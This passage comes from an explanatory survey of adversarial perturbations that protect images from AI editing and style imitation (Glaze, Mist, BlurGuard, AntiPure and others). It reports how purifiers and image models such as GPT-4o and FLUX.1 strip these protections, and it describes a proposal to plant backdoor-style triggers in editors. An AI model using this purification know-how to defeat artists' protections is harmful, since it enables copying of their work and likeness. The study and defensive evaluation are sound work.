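The eight case studies covered six schemes. Four, including VINE, are watermarks for tracing images. Only UnGANable and Mist are meant to make a model fail, so the study provides more evidence about invisible image changes in general than about protective perturbations.

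Stable Diffusion 3 restored 78% of the faces protected with UnGANable, compared with 48% for DiffPure and 63% for the slight blur. The 78% comes from the best of eight prompts, and the average was 69%. Larger and newer models usually removed more of the protection, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored only 63% of the faces.

Four of the case studies compared this approach with specialised removal methods. INSIGHT, for example, uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to what people see in it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among the three best matches for 1.3% of the generated pictures without purification, 48.2% with INSIGHT and 74.6% with FLUX.1. Even with FLUX.1, though, his style was the best match for only 4.1%, so the imitations were far from perfect.

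In one comparison, the specialised tool UnMarker removed a watermark more effectively than GPT-4o. When the researchers also cropped the pictures by 10%, UnMarker cut the detection rate of the Tree-Ring watermark to 18%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

The remaining comparison used human judges. The researchers protected photos of cats with Mist, purified them in different ways, and ran textual inversion on groups of five. In the first study, 15 people compared the generated pictures with ones generated from clean training photos. They judged more than 80% of the GPT-4o versions to be better depictions of a cat than the clean versions, but preferred the clean version to the LightShed one in over 85% of comparisons. In the second study, six people compared GPT-4o directly with LightShed and noisy upscaling, and judged the GPT-4o version a better depiction of a cat in 87% to 100% of pairs.

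These results show that GPT-4o produces attractive training pictures, but not that it restores what the owner wanted to protect. GPT-4o redraws the photo, and the judges rated how convincing a cat looked, not whether it was the same cat or had a particular artist's style. The first study also found no significant difference between pictures from clean photos and pictures from unpurified Mist-protected photos, so it cannot show how much protection there was to remove.

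### Attempts to build a resistant protection

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that would survive their own method. They changed UnGANable's program so that Stable Diffusion XL denoised the picture after every round, and the next round had to make the perturbation work again. The new perturbation survived in only about three of the 17 pictures whose protection had previously failed. The loss stopped improving after four rounds. A similar change to SIREN, a mark meant to carry over into models trained on a picture, failed completely. They tried only one way of including the denoiser, so this shows that the task is hard but not that it is impossible.

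A result from image classification is more encouraging for protectors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on others. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the classifier behind the purifiers was still wrong in 80.4% of cases on average. Purifiers may therefore share weaknesses that a protector could use. But the classifier was the same throughout, whereas a protector usually knows neither the purifier nor the editor.

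Four protections try to survive purification in different ways.

**DCT-Shield** changes the pattern strengths in a JPEG after they have been rounded, by up to a whole rounding step. In the earlier example, it could change a rounded strength of 40 to 50, and saving the picture again with the same settings would leave it at 50. The program searches for the changes that most distort the encoder's output. A variant changes only brightness, to help the protection survive stronger compression.

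In a test with 150 pictures, *DCT-Shield* made changes that were less visible than PhotoGuard's, with an FID between protected and original pictures of 35.0, compared with 57.8 for PhotoGuard. It disrupted edits about as much, with an FID of 316 compared with PhotoGuard's 337. In its examples, the protection still worked after compression at quality 65. The first version of the paper tested compression, cropping with resizing, and a public smoothing tool called AdvClean. It did not test DiffPure, GridPure or an image model asked to remove noise, so its results support claims about everyday processing but not about deliberate purification.

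**BlurGuard** makes the perturbation coarser, like the two-pixel perturbation that brightens both pixels. It divides the picture into regions, such as a face and the sky, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each:

x̃ = x + Σ Mᵣ · blur(δ, σᵣ), summed over all regions r,

where Mᵣ marks the region and σᵣ is the strength of the blur. The program chooses the blur so that the protected picture keeps roughly the original mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then optimises δ with PhotoGuard's encoder attack and a penalty for departing from that mix.

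Kim and colleagues tested the protection against seven purifiers, including JPEG, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure and GridPure. The table shows the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures. Higher values mean stronger protection.

| Protection | Before purification | After the most effective purifier for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 |
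| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 |

BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect after purification, scoring 107.9 compared with 116.2 before. This looks impressive partly because BlurGuard is much weaker to begin with. Its score after purification is only about 10% higher than AdvDM's, and part of every method's score at that stage may come from damage caused by the purifiers. BlurGuard's lead was larger for inpainting, at 162.9 compared with 133.8 for the next best method. It nearly disappeared when the researchers tested perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against FLUX.1, at 74.3 compared with 72.6 for PhotoGuard.

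The seven purifiers did not include cropping, a general image model with a denoising prompt, or a network trained on BlurGuard's own output. The last omission matters most once a tool is public, because a LightShed-style network could learn coarse patterns as well as fine ones.

**AntiPure** attacks the purifier instead of the model that the user trains afterwards. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, aim to

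maximise the difference between Pure(x + δ) and x + δ, with the usual limit on δ,

where Pure is the purifier. This is harder than attacking Stable Diffusion, because the purifier works directly on pixels and has no easily misled encoder. It also adds too little noise for a perturbation to change the overall structure of the picture. AntiPure therefore makes the purifier leave a fine grid in the picture. It also makes the purifier's noise predictions similar at different noise levels, so that it cannot adjust its work to the amount of noise.

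Yang and colleagues purified protected photos with GridPure and then trained DreamBooth on them. On VGGFace2, the generated faces scored 0.55 for similarity to the person with AntiPure and between 0.59 and 0.61 with four older protections. On CelebA-HQ, they scored 0.61 with AntiPure and 0.69 when the photos were neither protected nor purified. The person is therefore probably still recognisable, and the researchers say AntiPure makes fakes easier to spot but may not hide the person's identity.

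AntiPure's protection also depends on how thoroughly the user purifies the image. Anti-DreamBooth protected better than AntiPure after 10 rounds of GridPure (0.60 compared with 0.64), but AntiPure protected better after 40 rounds (0.60 compared with 0.64). A user who recognises AntiPure can therefore purify less. The design assumes white-box access to the purifier, and its main comparisons did not include noisy upscaling, IMPRESS or a general image model.

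**StyleGuard** moves features that describe the style of the whole picture towards those of a target picture. These features are less sensitive to changes in the image than local patterns, such as those Mist adds. *StyleGuard* (2025) reports that its perturbations withstand both DiffPure and noisy upscaling, and that after purification they protect paintings and faces better than earlier methods do. The paper appeared in May 2025, before EditorClean and the denoising prompts of Pleimling and colleagues, so it does not test against either.

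### A checklist for claims of resistance

A claim that a protection survives purification is credible if the researchers did the following:

1. **Purified unprotected pictures too.** Without this comparison, damage from the purifier looks like protection.
2. **Tried everyday processing.** This means JPEG at several qualities, resizing, slight blurring, and crops of both 1% and 10%, separately and together.
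3. **Tried noisy upscaling and a diffusion purifier at several strengths.** AntiPure shows that the strongest setting is not always the best one for the user.
4. **Asked current image models to remove the noise.** At least one should have a different design from the surrogate, and one should be a commercial service.
5. **Trained a remover on the tool's own output**, as LightShed does.
6. **Kept the user's best result for each picture**, as in the BlurGuard tests.
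7. **Ran the misuse itself after purification.** For editing, this means several editors, and for copying, a full training run with artists or people the model did not already know.
8. **Reported how much protection was left, as well as the percentage kept.** A weak protection can keep 93% of its effect and still stop few users.
9. **Had people check the result.** They should judge whether the purified picture still gives the user the face, style or scene that the owner wanted to protect.

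## Releasing protected material and keeping it protected

A perturbation that does well in tests can still fail because of how the owner releases the picture. The owner may set the strength too low, post the file to a website that shrinks it, or forget to remove an unprotected copy from an old blog.

### Choosing the strength

Most tools let the protector set the strength, and stronger perturbations are easier to see. Glaze's developers warn that its changes show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Thacker (2023) reports that they also recommend higher settings for smooth styles, such as character design and animation, because a forger can remove the protection from them more easily. A cartoonist may therefore have to choose between visible marks and weak protection, while a painter of textured landscapes can hide a strong perturbation among the brushstrokes.

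It helps to make two or three versions at different strengths and compare each with the original at full size, on a phone and on a large screen, starting with areas of skin, sky or blank paper.

A tool's own check is a poor guide to how well a picture is protected. WebGlaze, the free online version of Glaze, used to check each picture automatically and report an error if the protection seemed too weak. The Glaze team dropped this check after finding that it measured how much of the false style appeared in imitations, but not how much of the artist's own style remained. WebGlaze now assigns each artist to a broad style category, based on the first picture she uploads, and recommends a strength for that category. An artist who starts with ink drawings and later uploads flat digital illustrations may need to choose a higher setting herself.

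### Time and hardware

In June 2023, Glaze's highest quality setting took about 60 minutes per picture on a laptop, according to Thacker. At that rate, 100 pictures would take more than four days of continuous computing. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* reports that the 2024 version ran over five times faster on Macs with Apple chips and about 50% faster on other machines.

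According to the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, Nightshade can run on a graphics card only if the card is a supported Nvidia model with more than 4 GB of memory. Without one, a job that should take 20 minutes can take five hours if other large programs are using the computer's memory.

Many artists work on tablets or old computers, so WebGlaze does the processing on a server at the University of Chicago. It emails the result to the artist and deletes both versions. The service is open only to invited artists who don't use generative AI, and it limits how many pictures they can process per day and per week. The limits are enough for someone who posts new work occasionally, but protecting an old portfolio could take a long time. Artists also have to send their unprotected originals to the server, whereas the desktop program works offline.

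### Preparing the file and checking what the website serves

The Glaze Project recommends this order:

1. Finish all other changes, including resizing and visible watermarks.
2. Run Nightshade first and Glaze second, if using both. The two tools interfere with each other to some extent.
3. Keep the picture as a PNG, which stores every pixel exactly, until both tools have finished. Convert it to a JPEG only at the end.

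The last file conversion can weaken the protection. Mist lost most of its effect when Zhao and colleagues saved protected pictures as JPEGs before training, so a PNG or a high-quality JPEG is safer.

The website may then alter the file again. Zhang and colleagues point out that platforms re-encode pictures before any face recogniser receives them. If a site shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, the finest parts of the perturbation cancel out, as they do under a blur. Resizing the picture to the site's display size before protecting it avoids this loss.

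To find out what a site does to uploaded pictures, the protector can upload a protected test picture, download it without logging in, and test the downloaded copy in every size the site offers. It is best to start with an unimportant picture, because if the test fails, the picture has already been released without working protection.

Nightshade also requires the user to confirm a single word for the main subject, such as "car", and to put that word in the caption or near the picture so that a model in training associates it with the picture. The Glaze Project advises against labelling pictures as "Nightshaded", because companies could then filter them out easily.

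### Clean copies and records

Clean copies also turn up in easily overlooked places, such as old social media posts, shop listings, videos of work in progress and files sent to clients. The protector should replace or remove the ones she controls before relying on the protection. She should also avoid posting a clean detail of a protected picture, since anyone can compare the two and learn what the tool changed.

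She needs to keep the clean original offline. If she later switches to a better tool, she can apply it to the original instead of adding a second perturbation on top of the first.

A short record for each picture should list the tool, its version, the settings, the date and everywhere the file appeared. The version matters because releases can differ. Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) lists a bug in Glaze 1.1 that added far more visible artefacts than intended and was fixed in version 1.1.1. Hönig and colleagues used 1.1.1 in their main tests, so an artist who recorded that version knows their results apply to her pictures.

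### After someone breaks the tool

An update cannot repair files that other people have already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues add that even if an artist uploads a new version, an internet archive may still hold the old one.

Replacing the pictures on an artist's site with protected versions can still help against people who copy the site later, but she has to replace nearly all of them. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to imitate each artist. If an artist has 200 pictures online and replaces 90% of them, the 20 that remain are enough to imitate her.

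The artist can use her records to identify which pictures carry the broken protection. She can begin with those that are easiest to find, removing the ones that no longer bring in work and showing the others only at low resolution or to clients on request. For new work, she can wait until someone other than the tool's makers has tested the update. These steps don't affect copies a forger has already saved, so for those pictures she depends on legal remedies, which usually come after the misuse.

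### Glaze's record of use

Glaze has the best-documented public use of any style protection. The first public version came out in March 2023, and Glaze had a million downloads by July, according to slides by Shan (2023). WebGlaze followed in August 2023, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 in 2024. Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

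These figures show strong demand, but not how many artists the tools have protected. One person may download several versions, and WebGlaze users don't need to download anything. A download also doesn't show whether anyone tried to copy the artist's work, or whether the perturbation stopped them.

The Glaze team says the tool has little or no effect on styles that image generators already know, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. The team keeps the code private to make attacks harder, so outside researchers have to test the finished program without seeing how it works. Its page lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but not the later LightShed attack, the subject of the University of Cambridge's warning.

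The same page also makes the much bolder claim that cropping, compressing, resizing, adding noise and other simple changes do not break Glaze. In the tests by Hönig and colleagues, adding noise weakened the protection somewhat, and adding noise and then upscaling weakened it greatly. An artist who reads only that claim would probably trust Glaze too much.

Some platforms build protection into software that artists already use. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, offers Glaze as part of its service. Users don't need a separate program, but they depend on the site's capacity. Arts Help reported that when Cara gained many new users in May 2024, it temporarily switched Glaze off.

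The drawing app ibisPaint can add a perturbation, called AI Disturbance, when users save a picture. Engadget's *IbisPaint launches an AI Disturbance tool* describes the result as slightly grainy and notes that users can adjust the strength. The company's examples show AI copies becoming less like the original as the strength rises, but they do not show whether the feature still works if a forger removes the grain first. The app's store listing, *ibis Paint X*, still advertises the feature.

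### What the August 2026 survey found

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 34 protections against generative editing and personalisation and found no sustained evidence from real use for any of them. For 21, all the evidence came from the researchers' own laboratory setups. For another ten, the only outside evidence came from human studies, such as ratings of picture quality.

Only three papers went further. DORMANT tested its protection on six commercial animation services, and IDProtector tested its own on several closed image generators. AIR, which protects photos against face swapping, used Amazon's face recognition service to score the swapped pictures, so the outside system measured the result but was not the one the protection had to defeat.

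The 34 do not include MIRAGE, which its developers tested on three commercial editors, or Glaze, which the survey covers under protections against training. The survey grades Glaze "External" rather than "Operational", despite its millions of downloads. To show that a protection works in real use, researchers would have to follow it through platform processing and service updates over a long period. Zhang and colleagues call for tests that measure the effects of both, along with picture quality and the computation required.

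### Whether partial protection helps

Salman and colleagues defend imperfect protection because it makes misuse harder. The Glaze team argues that artists suffer harm every day and that "a protective tool can have a huge impact even if it eventually is broken".

Hönig and colleagues warn that insecure protections "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work", which can leave artists worse off than if they had used no tool. The protection also lowers the quality of their pictures. Glaze was changed in response to the researchers' attack, but The Decoder reports that the researchers considered the changes insufficient.

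The Glaze team summarises its critics' position as "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". This goes further than the critics' paper, which warns that such harm is possible and asks for very strong evidence before anyone promotes a tool to the public.

The disagreement depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of would-be copiers whom the protection stops, and let k be the factor by which the artist's exposure to copiers grows because she feels safer. Leaving aside picture quality and computing time, the protection helps if

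k · (1 − s) < 1.

If a tool stops 30% of copiers, it helps as long as the artist's exposure grows by less than about 43%. If it stops only 5%, an increase of just over 5% cancels the benefit. An illustrator who has to post her work to find clients would be exposed almost as much without the tool, so even a weak one may be worth using. The risk of ending up worse off is greatest for someone who could have kept the pictures offline.

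Neither side cites measurements of s or k among real artists. The Glaze team could measure k by giving WebGlaze invitations to a random half of the artists on a waiting list, then comparing how many pictures each group posts and at what size. The other half could receive invitations after the trial. To estimate s, researchers could count the usable imitation models of each group's work on public sharing sites. They could also survey forgers, since deterrence depends on how many of them filter pictures before training. The Glaze team would be right if protected artists posted no more than the others and fewer people copied them, while the warning by Hönig and colleagues would be justified if protected artists posted much more and forgers copied them just as often.

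### Asking model developers to cooperate

Under the arrangement that Salman and colleagues propose, a developer would issue immunising perturbations itself and plant them in each new editor as *backdoors*, patterns that the model learns to react to in a fixed way. It could do this by minimising

ordinary training loss + λ · ‖f′(x + δ) − t‖²,

where f′ is the new editor, x + δ is an immunised photo, t is a useless output such as a grey picture, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The new editor would then learn to edit ordinary photos well and to fail on immunised ones.

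Training a model to react to a perturbation would not stop someone who removes the perturbation before editing. The developer would also have to keep training its models for every perturbation it had ever issued. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers encourage or even compel developers to take part.

They name no developer that had agreed to the scheme. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues still rated PhotoGuard's evidence as laboratory-based, which suggests no company had put the scheme into operation.

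Other schemes leave the picture unchanged and ask developers to respect a stated wish. Dellinger (2026), in *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*, describes a registry that Blanchett's non-profit, RSL Media, opened in June 2026. People in the United States and the European Union can use it to prohibit AI uses of their likeness or permit them, either freely or on certain terms. AI systems can look up a person's entry before including their likeness in training data. Dellinger found no apparent means of making companies comply, and names no company that has promised to check the registry.

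A machine-readable opt-out is a similar notice attached to a page or file. Cara adds "NoAI" tags to uploaded pictures, but the site cannot enforce them, according to Linearity's *Everything you need to know about Cara, the anti-AI social media platform*. Some opt-outs do have legal force. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to honour machine-readable copyright reservations.

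| Measure | What the developer has to do | What it covers | What happens if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation alone | Nothing | Each protected file | The model may still fail on the file |
| PhotoGuard's proposal | Train every new model to fail on old perturbations | Each immunised file | Protection against new models depends on transfer |
| Human Consent Registry | Check the registry before training | The registered person's likeness | No apparent penalty |
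| Machine-readable opt-out | Keep marked material out of training | Marked pages or files | Possible legal consequences in the EU for copyright reservations |

A registry entry or an opt-out doesn't reduce picture quality or require a graphics card, so a protector can use either alongside a perturbation. Both work best with companies that want to obey the law or protect their reputation. They don't stop a forger who fine-tunes an open model at home.
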